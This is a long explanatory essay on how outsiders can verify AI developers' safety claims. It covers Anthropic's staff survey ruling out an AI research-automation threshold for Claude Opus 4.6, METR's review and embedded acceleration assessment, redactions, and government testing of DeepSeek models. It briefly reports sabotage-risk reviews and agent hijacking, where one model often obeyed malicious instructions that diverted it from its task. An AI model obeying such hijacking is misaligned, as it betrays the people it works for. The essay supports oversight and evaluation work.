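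Anyone can repeat the arithmetic that converts chip counts or parameters into operations. Testing whether compute predicts capability is harder because it requires reliable compute figures for many models, along with their scores. An outsider who uses public compute estimates may mistake an error in them for a gain in efficiency.

To confirm identity and completeness, a checker has to trace which training runs contributed to the finished model. A developer might train a large model, use its answers to teach a smaller one (distillation), and report only the operations used to train the smaller model. The Commission's guidelines address a related case. According to Technology's Legal Edge, a distilled model can count as general-purpose because of the compute that went into the original.

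Outsiders can publish estimates of training compute, as Nesov did, and developers can choose to correct them. A third party that sees the logs may have to keep the exact figure confidential because it helps reveal how efficient a company's methods are. The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk, but it must also protect trade secrets, a condition reproduced by Mishcon de Reya. The public might therefore learn that a model is on the list without learning its training compute.

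## Ruling out a capability by surveying 16 employees

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model, in February 2026, it had to decide whether the model could replace its junior researchers. Most of the company's automated tests had become too easy to settle the question, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. In May, METR's outside review, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), agreed that the risk was very low but found Anthropic's evidence insufficient to show this.

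### Tests that had become too easy

Anthropic's safety policy set a capability threshold called AI R&D-4. A model reaches it if it can do all the work of an entry-level Anthropic researcher who works remotely. The company worries that models able to do AI research on their own could speed up progress so much that its methods for assessing and reducing risk no longer work.

Anthropic had built sets of research tasks to help rule this ability out. A low score would be strong evidence against the ability, because a junior researcher should be able to do most of the tasks. A high score would only mean that the company had to look more closely. The table shows some of the results from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which it published with the model.

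| Task | Threshold | Opus 4.6 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Speeding up a kernel (a small, heavily used piece of code) | 100 times | 190 times, or 427 with an experimental harness |
| Speeding up the training of a small language model | 4 times | 34 times |
| Second set of AI research tasks | 0.6 | 0.61 |
| Forecasting, hard version (a lower error is better) | 5.3 | 5.86 |
| Writing a compiler for a new programming language, complex cases | 90% | 66% |

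Opus 4.6 missed the last two thresholds, but Anthropic judged that most of the tests were saturated, with scores too high to help rule out the capability. The kernel result also suggests that tests can understate a model's capability when elicitation is weak. The experimental harness more than doubled the speed-up, to a level that Anthropic estimated would take a human expert over 40 hours to reach.

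Some evidence still supported ruling out the capability. Anthropic looked at how its staff used the model and found a significant number of research tasks that Opus 4.6 had failed but a junior researcher would have found straightforward. Better prompts might have changed some of these results, but the tasks at least came from actual work.

### The survey

Anthropic asked 16 of its technical staff whether better tools and scaffolding could turn Opus 4.6 into a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Eleven said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said the model could already do the job. Five of the 16 therefore initially placed the model at or near the threshold.

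Anthropic then contacted those five. Several had given other answers that seemed inconsistent, such as doubting that the model could handle week-long tasks even with human help. According to Anthropic, all five either had been thinking of an easier or different threshold or became more pessimistic on reflection. It reported the final result as 0 out of 16.

Asking about inconsistent answers was reasonable, but Anthropic did not report asking the other eleven employees to reconsider theirs. Suppose the question had confused four people, leading two to overrate the model and two to underrate it. Following up only with those who rated the model highly would correct the overestimates and leave the underestimates in place. METR raised a similar concern, that employees might feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in conversation than on a form. METR called this a minor issue because Anthropic's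 summaries of the conversations did not suggest strong pressure.

A good argument for surveying staff is that they had used the model on real research, which lasts longer and is less well defined than any of the tests. Anthropic deliberately included people who were not heavy users, because heavy users may have work that is unusually easy to automate. It acknowledged the drawback that people with little experience of a model cannot judge it well.

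The written comments were more informative than the count. Some respondents reported that Opus 4.6, with some help, could sometimes finish a junior researcher's week-long task in less than a day. They also found that it lost track of context in large codebases and struggled to revise its plans when it learned something new. An evaluator could design tests for those weaknesses.

Anthropic called the rule-out "more tenuous than for any previous model" and expected that models in the near future would probably cross the threshold. As a precaution, it also promised the report on sabotage risk that its policy would have required if Opus 4.6 had crossed the threshold. Because Anthropic had promised this report and the required security measures were already in place, a mistaken rule-out would have made little difference to its immediate duties under the policy.

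Outsiders still objected to the method. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the AI commentator Zvi wrote that Anthropic was right to release the model with its existing protections, but that its system for making such decisions had broken down. He thought every other company's system was worse.

### What "below 50%" leaves open

The published summary did not include the questionnaire, but Anthropic shared the questions with METR. The lowest possible answer to the most important question was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An employee who thought the model had almost no chance of replacing a junior researcher had to choose the same answer as one who thought the chances were nearly even.

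Suppose 15 employees all think there is a 1% chance that a model can replace a researcher, and another 15 all think the chance is 49%. Both groups would give the same survey answers, so the results cannot favour either belief. But if a company released ten models with a 1% chance each, there would be about a 10% chance that at least one could replace a researcher. With a 49% chance each, on average about five could.

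A larger survey would not solve this problem, because 1,500 answers of "below 50%" would fit both beliefs just as well. By contrast, if a model fails 15 independent attempts at a task, the formula for repeated failures puts a 95% upper limit of about 18% on its success rate, and further failures lower the limit. The formula does not apply to 15 opinions, because an opinion is not an attempt at the job. At best, the opinions indicate how many other employees would give the same answer.

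METR recommended adding an option such as "below 1%", or letting people enter any percentage. It also recommended surveying more people and describing how much access each person had to the model.

The wording could also have affected the answers. Anthropic titled the survey "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey", after the stricter level of protection that the results might trigger, and told respondents that it was one of the main inputs to that decision. The key question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR thought this could encourage employees to understate the model's abilities, but rated the issue as minor.

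METR found two mistakes in how Anthropic reported the results. Anthropic had counted one of the five people it contacted again among those who believed the model was below the threshold, although that person never directly answered the question. Anthropic told METR that the person "was clearly answering something different". An accurate summary would have been that 15 people put the chance below 50% after the follow-up and one did not answer. Anthropic had also asked about "modest" improvements to scaffolding but left out that word in its Risk Report, which made the result seem to cover more ambitious improvements than the respondents had considered. METR expected Anthropic to correct both mistakes.

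### How well people judge AI's effect on their work

METR also doubted that employees could answer such questions accurately, partly because of its own research on programmers. In early 2025, it ran an experiment in which experienced open-source developers were allowed to use AI on a randomly chosen set of their tasks. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (confidence interval 2% to 39%). Yet the developers believed that AI had made them 20% faster (Dubach, 2026).

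The slowdown is no longer a good guide to how AI tools affect developers' speed. METR (2026) describes a second experiment, begun in August 2025. Tasks took 18% less time with AI for ten developers from the original study and 4% less for 47 new recruits, but both confidence intervals include no effect. METR considers these results unreliable and probably too low, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, and between 30% and 50% said they had held back some tasks to avoid doing them unaided. METR thinks AI probably speeds developers up more than it did in early 2025, but cannot tell by how much and is redesigning the study.

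METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April. It asked mainly how much more value they created with AI, since people might use AI to build useful extras they would never have spent days making by hand. O'Reilly's *Coding Was Never a Bottleneck* (2026) puts the self-reported gains at 1.4 to 2 times. Anthropic's 16 employees reported productivity gains from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%, or twice as much work. Some of the spread may reflect their different jobs, but nobody measured how much work they did.

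If Anthropic's employees overrated AI as the open-source developers did, they would have been too ready to think Opus 4.6 could replace a colleague, and the rule-out would be safer than it looks. But estimating the time saved on a finished task is different from predicting what engineers could build around a model in three months. METR was especially sceptical of such predictions from people who had not spent much time with the model. METR's experiment shows that people can badly misjudge AI's effect on their work, but not whether the 16 overrated or underrated Opus 4.6.

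### From a junior researcher to a catastrophe

The survey carried more weight in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), a wider assessment of the company's models. There, Anthropic concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research in any field was very low. The argument has four steps:

1. Staff do not believe that Opus 4.6 can replace a junior researcher, so it probably cannot.
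2. A model that cannot replace a junior researcher cannot automate AI research as a whole.
3. AI research serves as an early proxy for other fields, so the model cannot automate research on energy or weapons either.
4. Without that ability, the model is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by accelerating technology.

METR's criticisms of the survey apply to the first step. METR thought the third step was probably right but needed an explicit argument, such as a comparison of AI with human experts in several fields. It also objected to the fourth step, because AI could greatly accelerate research without automating all of it. For example, if people spend 80% of a project's time writing code, running experiments and analysing results, and AI reduces that time to almost nothing, the project would go nearly five times as fast, even with people still making every decision about what to study.

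METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, because it had evidence that Anthropic's argument did not use. It had run its own tests on Opus 4.6, and the public had used the model for months without any credible report that it had automated a dangerous field of research. With only the evidence in the original Risk Report, METR would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low.

The absence of such reports is fairly good evidence, since many people were using the model and some would have had reason to publicise a dramatic result. But this evidence became available only after the release, so it could not have helped Anthropic decide whether to go ahead. It also cannot help assess a model that a company keeps for internal use. METR's tests were not decisive either, because the confidence interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon extended beyond a working week.

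METR has not always needed so much outside evidence. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) found that Anthropic's evidence about the older Claude Opus 4 was strong enough to support the conclusion that sabotage risk was low. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the promised sabotage report on Opus 4.6 and again agreed with Anthropic, but said it would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

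### What METR saw and what it could publish

Anthropic gave METR more evidence than it gave the public, though not everything.

| Evidence | Published by Anthropic | Also shared with METR |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Staff survey | Counts of first answers, final result, summary of comments | Questions, summaries of the follow-up conversations |
| Monitoring for faster AI progress | A low-confidence estimate that progress had been steady | Some of the results |
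| Use of the model by staff | A short statement about failed tasks | More details, examples of mistakes |
| Internal review of the Risk Report | Nothing | The review |

METR found that Anthropic's published summaries of the survey and the monitoring were generally consistent with the private material. The private material made METR more confident that the risk was low, but METR would not have been confident enough without the outside evidence.

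Anthropic did not ask METR to comment on any redactions in this part of the Risk Report. It simply left out the questionnaire and other internal evidence, and METR did not assess whether that was justified. Readers can easily overlook such an omission. In the 2025 sabotage report, by contrast, Anthropic marked each passage it removed, and METR judged the removals justified on balance.

A non-disclosure agreement gave Anthropic the right to examine METR's review before publication. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR could have told readers if it had. But Anthropic also held a general veto over publication. It allowed METR to say publicly that the review was taking place, which would have made a veto harder to conceal. METR said that the two organisations were still piloting the process, and that it wants future agreements to let companies redact sensitive information but not block a whole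 review.

METR sent Anthropic a list of its objections in March and a draft of its review in April. In May, METR (2026) published two versions of the finished review, an original that assessed the Risk Report as it stood and an updated one that assumed Anthropic would make the expected corrections. It recommended reading the original. Both record the miscounted answer, though the updated one mentions it only in a footnote and an appendix.

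### The five checks

The survey question specified a deadline and a probability, which makes it more testable than many expert judgments. But nobody could score the answers unless Anthropic spent three months trying to turn Opus 4.6 into a junior researcher. Anthropic also had not decided in advance how many positive answers would stop it from ruling out the capability, and it gave no number for its final claim that the risk was "very low".

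The public could see only summaries of the evidence, although the System Card's counts showed that five people had first answered differently. METR saw more of the evidence because Anthropic agreed to share it. A regulator that wanted to examine the follow-up more closely would need the original messages or a chance to question the employees.

Outsiders cannot repeat the survey, because they have not used the model for Anthropic's research and do not know exactly what Anthropic's junior researchers do. The company could put neutral questions to a second, larger group and ask for percentages. Anyone can dispute the reasoning behind the later steps of the argument.

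Anthropic acknowledged that some of the surveyed staff's experience came from versions of Opus 4.6 earlier than the final one, so it is uncertain which version each answer was based on. METR learned about the missing answer through correspondence with Anthropic. To confirm that the results were complete, a checker would need the original forms and a list of everyone Anthropic invited.

METR published serious criticism, so Anthropic did not use its veto to suppress all bad news. But outsiders can't tell whether it would have allowed a review that concluded the risk was high. METR got better terms for its next report, on Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies could decide which private evidence it disclosed but had no editorial control (METR, 2026). Outside review of Anthropic's own reports was still not automatic. In August 2026, the company reported signs that its models were getting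 faster at automated research (Axios, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, could have requested an external review of that report but had not (Zvi, *Anthropic Risk Report*, 2026).

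## An outside team inside Anthropic, and the evidence it could not publish

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic let METR study its research from the inside. METR wanted to know how much AI was already speeding up the development of new models, a larger question than whether one model could replace a junior researcher. On 5 November, METR reported that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI. Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful in reaching these conclusions.

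### Eleven weeks at the company

METR's staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team did roughly 27 person-weeks of work, equivalent to about two and a half people working full time. It held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse the data.

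Much of this material had never been open to outsiders. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's list of the material, which includes measurements from each stage of training and forecasts of how a future model would perform. METR did not test the unreleased models. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that METR neither asked for nor received access to try them, and that Anthropic could decline individual requests for data. METR therefore had outside-the-box access, meaning access to information about the models but not to the models themselves. It took the unreleased models' scores from Anthropic's records and reviewed them without replicating them.

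Midway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped one planned part, a check of how it split its computing between improving capabilities and safety work. This shows that the company could narrow the scope, although it was not suppressing a finding, because METR had not yet reached a conclusion on that part. METR also disclosed that one member of its team had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

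While the assessment was in progress, Anthropic announced a broader arrangement. It said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started to give a METR team "employee-like access". Six METR employees received Anthropic equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, adds that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, whereas it had a general veto over METR's review of its February Risk Report. Anthropic can still require some redactions.

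The announcement also says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the financial part of this standard fairly well. The operational part is harder to meet for any evaluator that needs a company's private data, because the company has to invite it back. METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

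### Two lines through the scores

METR's main published measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of technical notes, describes AECI as covering about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Anthropic combines these results with Epoch AI's public data, but the two sets overlap so little that AECI scores are not directly comparable with public ECI scores.

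To detect a speed-up, an analyst fits a straight line to the scores before some date *T* and another to the scores after it. If the lines meet at *T*, the fitted score at time *t* is

$$C(t)=\begin{cases}a+b_1(t-T), & t<T\\ a+b_2(t-T), & t\ge T\end{cases}$$

The speed-up is the ratio of the slopes, *b*₂/*b*₁. With October 2025 as the dividing date, METR estimated a ratio of 1.9. dprkay, who made new versions of METR's graph, puts the recent trend at 29 points a year (*dprkay's Shortform*, 2026). With METR's ratio, that implies an earlier trend of about 15 points a year. Anthropic would then have made as much progress in the past year as it would have made in nearly two years at its old pace.

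The estimate depends heavily on how the analyst sets up the fit. The table gives METR's results and one fit by dprkay.

| Analysis | Speed-up |
| --- | --- |
| METR's main fit | 1.9 |
| 95% confidence interval for that fit | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Alternative analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| dprkay's fit, with a one-time jump as well as a new slope | 1.63 |

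Brinsa explains that the interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, and leaves out the uncertainty from choosing which models to include.

The range of 1.1 to 2.9 comes from different assumptions about how the difficulty of tasks is distributed. The index's arbitrary zero and unit do not affect the ratio of the slopes, but the data do not establish that a point near the top of the scale represents as much progress as a point near the bottom. If each point gained since October 2025 were worth only 0.6 of an earlier one, the speed-up would be 0.6 × 1.9, or about 1.1. METR found that most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well, so the scores are not enough to determine which is right.

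A one-time jump can also look like a faster trend. Suppose a company steadily gains 15 points a year, except that one unusually large model adds an extra 8 points halfway through the final year. If an analyst fits a line to evenly spaced models from the start of that year without allowing for the jump, the line rises by about 24 points a year, 1.6 times the underlying rate. The analyst can tell the two apart by checking the models that came after the jump, which would fall below the line if the old pace had resumed.

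Several of those later Anthropic models are unreleased. Mowshowitz writes that one could argue from the public models alone for a single jump when the company introduced its larger Mythos models, with no lasting change in pace. That argument is hard to maintain once the unreleased models are included, which raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. dprkay's fit allows for both a jump and a faster trend afterwards. The clearest evidence for distinguishing these possibilities is therefore Anthropic's own scores for models that nobody outside the company can run.

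METR offered two explanations for why the figure was lower, at 1.4, when it used all developers' models. The index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, which would make the rivals' scores less reliable.

METR's overall judgment, that the pace had roughly doubled, relied on more than the index. The team was not unanimous, and METR wrote that a true factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it. The judgment applies only to well-specified tasks, which have answers that someone can grade. METR was uncertain how far the gains carry over to less clearly defined work. AP (2026) omitted this limit when it summarised the finding as Anthropic "developing its artificial intelligence systems around twice as quickly" as a year earlier.

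### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

The index can show that progress became faster, but not why. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up by October 2026. If the pace was 1.9 times the old one, AI would account for 0.72 of the extra 0.9 and everything else for 0.18. If AI's share were 20% instead, those two figures would swap but every score in the index would be the same, so the 80% estimate needs other evidence.

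METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. Beyond that, the published evidence is mixed, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the change was due to AI. According to Brinsa, one researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and that AI had led them to try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal Slack polls, employees said on average that the best internal model made them 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated these polls, like the survey of 16 employees, as very loose evidence.

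Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, tried to work out how much AI would have to speed up researchers in order to double the pace of progress. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version. Her calculation starts from the fact that models improve through both more training compute and better algorithms. If these contribute *c* and *s* to the yearly rate of progress, and *c* stays fixed, doubling the total requires algorithms to contribute 2(*s* + *c*) − *c*. Compared with before, algorithmic progress must speed up by a factor of

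$$\frac{2s+c}{s}=2+\frac{c}{s}$$

This gives 2.5 if compute used to contribute half as much as algorithms and 3 if it contributed equally, which matches Cotra's rough range. She widens the range to 2–3 to allow for uncertainty about the total and AI's share of it.

Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. In Cotra's simple model the two matter equally, so speeding up labour alone by a factor of *x* speeds up discovery by only √*x*. Speeding up discovery by a factor of 2 to 3 therefore requires speeding up labour by a factor of 4 to 9. Good ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so she puts the required labour factor at about 10, a very uncertain estimate.

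That is surprisingly close to the 12 from the Slack polls, but the match only weakly supports METR's attribution. Cotra assumes that AI caused the speed-up and calculates what would follow. The polls measure how people feel about their productivity, and METR's experiment with open-source developers showed that such feelings can be very wrong.

Soon after METR published, the LessWrong writer nostalgebraist proposed a rival explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), which was that Anthropic had perhaps got the same benefit from large-scale training in reasoning as OpenAI, but a year later. OpenAI's models had also begun improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced its reasoning models. Nobody credited that change to AI doing research, because AI agents were not yet good enough. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025. Public data gives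 the explanation some support, since Epoch AI found that reasoning models seemed to drive the acceleration in three of its four measures.

METR partly agrees with this account. It thinks causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025, but it disagrees about why the faster pace has continued. According to Cotra, Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for crediting AI, so readers cannot see the evidence that led METR to a different view.

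Anthropic had previously asked readers to accept an attribution they could not check, but in the opposite direction. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimated that, by the time Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the company had made at least half a year's normal progress in two months. Such a jump raised the question of whether AI was already accelerating the work. Anthropic's own report on the model attributed the gains to human research, and acknowledged that the most direct evidence for this was the hardest to substantiate publicly.

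The two attributions are compatible, since AI's share could have grown between the reports. The first was reassuring and the second alarming, but outsiders can't check one much more easily than the other, so it would be hard to defend being sceptical of only the reassuring one.

### Whether the speed-up had reached a factor of two

Anthropic had already addressed the question in its August 2026 Risk Report. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the public version said Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code merged into the company's production codebases and AI was significantly speeding up internal research. Brinsa quotes the qualification that followed: "but not yet by a factor of 2."

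METR read a private version that was less definite than the public one. Its central estimate of the speed-up was just below two, and Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

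The public wording was consistent with Anthropic's best estimate, but someone who reads "not yet" has no reason to suspect a figure of 1.97, or that the company considered it plausible that the true figure was already above two. A redaction mark would have warned readers that something was missing, but this sentence looked complete, so only someone who had read both versions could notice the omission. Finding it was one of the clearest benefits of METR's access, and readers can understand the criticism without seeing the rest of the private report.

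The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold at the same number. As Cotra summarises the July 2026 version, a model development programme meets the threshold if the company observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and if automation by AI is a plausible cause. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

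A "factor of two" can also refer to different comparisons. Benzinga's account of the August report compares research with what it would be without AI, while the threshold compares progress with its past pace. METR estimates that progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and that AI accounts for 80% of the increase. Without AI, the pace would be 1.18 times the old one, so AI makes progress about 1.6 times (1.9/1.18) as fast as it would otherwise be. Anthropic's speed-up could therefore be well below two compared with research without AI, but close to two compared with the past. METR also thinks Anthropic may have progressed unusually slowly during the baseline period, March 2024 to October 2025. If so, doubling that pace would not double the fastest rate the company had sustained earlier.

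Anthropic changed its position again in November. In its S-1, the filing a company makes with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public, it first said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra replied on 6 November that, on her reading of METR's findings, the company had already crossed it. On 10 November, Anthropic amended the filing to say it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, and said it was not relying on what it had observed from current ones.

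The policy allows this because it requires only an expectation. Declaring the threshold early is also cautious, because any duties attached to it start sooner. But outsiders can check an expectation less easily than an observation. Nobody can compare it with the future models until they exist, and METR could not publish details of forecasts. The filing also does not settle whether METR was right about the July models.

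Anthropic's incentives are less clear here than when it rules out a capability. A company that says it is accelerating may take on new duties, but it may also impress investors reading its prospectus. The statement carries more weight than an ordinary announcement because companies can face legal penalties for misleading investors, but readers still cannot see how the company reached its conclusion.

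### The redactions

Under the agreement, Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the assessment. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions, and could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any finding depended significantly on the missing material. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a statement that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative".

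METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. According to Bot Mutiny, the evidence it could not discuss includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. The table improves on the February Risk Report, which did not mark its omissions, because it shows readers of the November assessment roughly what is missing and which conclusions are affected. For example, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's finding that no obvious bottleneck would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Readers can see that this finding rests on analysis METR could not publish and give it less weight than the trend in the index.

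Mowshowitz takes METR to be implying that a stronger case lies behind the public one. Even if he is right, there is no good reason to think the missing pages contain proof, because METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had multiple plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain. This ambiguity makes the redactions a greater loss to readers, because another careful team might have come to a different conclusion. If the evidence pointed clearly in one direction, any competent reviewer would reach the same verdict, and readers would lose little by accepting METR's.

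In its October announcement, Anthropic gave two general reasons for withholding information from the public: some could help malicious actors, and some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive. Only the second reason clearly applies to this assessment. Anthropic described the redactions to METR as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder responsible for the company's safety policy, repeated the point on X and conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

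This is a serious argument even for someone with no interest in Anthropic's profits. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for the whole industry to slow down, and publishing ways to speed up research would have the opposite effect. But the same redaction protects both the public and the company's lead over its rivals, so an outsider cannot tell which of the two was the reason for it. The argument is also stronger for a description of a training method, which could help a competitor directly, than for a single figure showing how fast algorithms had improved. The figure would probably help much less, though rivals might learn from it where large gains were available.

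The argument also does not explain why nobody else can see the material in private. Liam Byrne, who chairs the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee of the British House of Commons, wrote to Anthropic about the assessment on 27 November. In *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (2026), Pip White, the company's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but could not provide the unredacted version or the omitted information. White accepted that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that the company continues to assess.

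Byrne (2026) replied the same day in a letter also titled *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. He recognised the case for not publishing commercially sensitive material, but argued that this did not rule out confidential disclosure to a parliamentary committee, and asked for a copy by 11 December. Anthropic could reasonably worry about leaks, since each new reader adds to the risk. That is a reason for secure handling and a short list of readers, but it does not obviously justify refusing to show a committee of elected representatives what the company had already shown to the staff of a non-profit.

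### Why evaluators should publish their evidence

Cotra (2026) argued against this kind of dependence on evaluators' judgment in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, which came out in September, six weeks before METR published. She objected to the growing interest in having third parties "verify" companies' safety claims. She thought most of those claims were too imprecise to verify or disprove, and that the science of how people might lose control of AI was too young to have agreed methods. She therefore argued that evaluators should investigate the important questions as scientists would and publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that readers can form their own views.

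Her first reason is that published evidence lets AI companies learn from one another. Companies will need shared safety standards, and to develop them, each must know the others' practices in enough detail to try them. Legal and social obstacles make it hard for competitors to exchange such details privately, so their staff mostly learn from public documents. Cotra finds that these rarely include enough practical detail.

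Cotra also wants to involve scientists from outside the companies, who currently know too little to take part effectively. These scientists could be harmed by a catastrophe but would gain much less than employees from faster progress, so she expects their involvement to change how the industry balances safety and speed.

The remaining reason is that if a team works inside a company and publishes only a verdict, outsiders can't tell whether it did a good job. When evaluators have to explain their evidence and methods, outsiders can more easily recognise the competent ones, and a company gains less by hiring a friendly one.

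Cotra accepts that evaluators cannot publish everything, because they have limited time and companies have secrets to protect. She gives the example of METR's August investigation of an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR published its methods but not its prompts or code. Even so, she believes a careful reader could interpret the findings about as well as she could. Readers would still have to trust that the evaluators were not lying, but would no longer have to trust the evaluators' judgment on hard scientific questions.

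The November assessment falls well short of this standard, and METR acknowledges that readers have to rely on its judgment much more than would be ideal. Her first reason also applies less well here, because sharing a method for monitoring a model makes everyone safer, while sharing how one company doubled its pace may simply help the others go faster. Her other reasons still apply fully. Outside scientists could contribute a great deal to a question as uncertain as AI's share of the speed-up, and their criticism would show how well METR had answered it.

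Companies and evaluators could make assessments easier to verify without publishing research secrets. METR could give ranges where exact figures are too sensitive, or state how much each kind of unpublished evidence changed its estimate. Anthropic could agree to release older material once it no longer offered competitors an advantage, although this might be too late to influence the decision the evidence concerned.

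### What a reader can still check

The published data allows some scrutiny. dprkay used METR's graph to compare several trends, with and without the unreleased models. nostalgebraist found the change in Anthropic's pace in the ordinary Epoch index, so readers do not have to rely on AECI to believe that something changed in late 2025. METR also tests public models itself. Two weeks after the assessment, Kinniment and colleagues published evidence on abilities relevant to AI research, and none of it depends on the scores Anthropic reports for unreleased models.

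METR labels the unreleased models on its graph with numbers. dprkay noticed that two of them have the same dates as public models and differ from them by only 1.6 or 1.7 points, about three weeks' progress at the current rate, and guessed that they were other versions of the same models. If Anthropic eventually releases any of the numbered models and says which is which, outsiders can test them and check the scores. This would not help with models that the company never releases.

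METR's finding of a large speed-up deserves somewhat more trust if the team did not expect it. According to Mowshowitz, the METR team had not expected substantial acceleration, and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Anthropic's agreement adds less support, because the company supplied the data.

None of these checks covers the 80% attributed to AI, the analysis of bottlenecks, or the forecasts. For those, the public has only METR's statement that it examined the evidence and found it persuasive enough.

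### The five checks

METR's main claim is more testable than most statements about the pace of AI because it specifies a company, two periods and a type of task. It implies that if the faster trend continues, Anthropic's best models should gain about 29 index points in the year to October 2027, compared with about 15 at the old pace. However, saturated benchmarks could make the result less clear, and a range of 1.3 to 3 allows for very different outcomes. To test AI's share directly, Anthropic would have to run some randomly chosen projects without AI. METR's second experiment with programmers suggests that many researchers would refuse.

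The public can see the index trend and METR's descriptions of the rest of the evidence. METR could see far more because Anthropic chose to cooperate, but it had no right to that access. Parliament had asked twice and had so far obtained only the public version.

Anyone can refit the trend from the published graph, but only people with access to the unpublished material can repeat the inference from evidence to cause. Because METR's own team disagreed, it would be useful for a second evaluator to examine the same files and record its estimate before learning METR's.

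METR compared the public and private versions of the August report, which is a good way to find omissions from the public one. METR had less protection against gaps in the private material, because Anthropic ran the tests on its unreleased models, kept the records and could turn down requests. An auditor would want to check those records against the computing logs.

METR kept sole control of its methods and conclusions, and it used that freedom to publish a finding that Anthropic's August report had avoided. It could also tell readers where the redactions mattered. But Anthropic alone decided what to redact, and METR had no neutral person to appeal to. Someone with access to the full text and no stake in Anthropic's business could review disputed redactions, which would also spare METR from arguing about them with a company it hopes to visit again.

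## Government laboratories that test models themselves

METR took the scores of Anthropic's unreleased models from the company's own records. Two government laboratories run their own tests instead: the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, and the AI Security Institute (AISI), part of Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. How much of their work an outsider can repeat depends largely on whether the developer has published the model's weights.

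### DeepSeek

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, lets anyone download its models. In September 2025, CAISI compared three of them (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American models (GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Claude Opus 4). It used 19 benchmarks, some public and some private, and built the private ones with universities and other federal agencies. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* gives the main results.

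| Subject | Finding |
| --- | --- |
| Software engineering and hacking tasks | The best American model solved over 20% more than V3.1 |
| Cost | One American model did similar work for 35% less than V3.1 |
| Agent hijacking (malicious instructions that divert an AI agent from its task) | R1-0528 was 12 times as likely to obey as leading American models |
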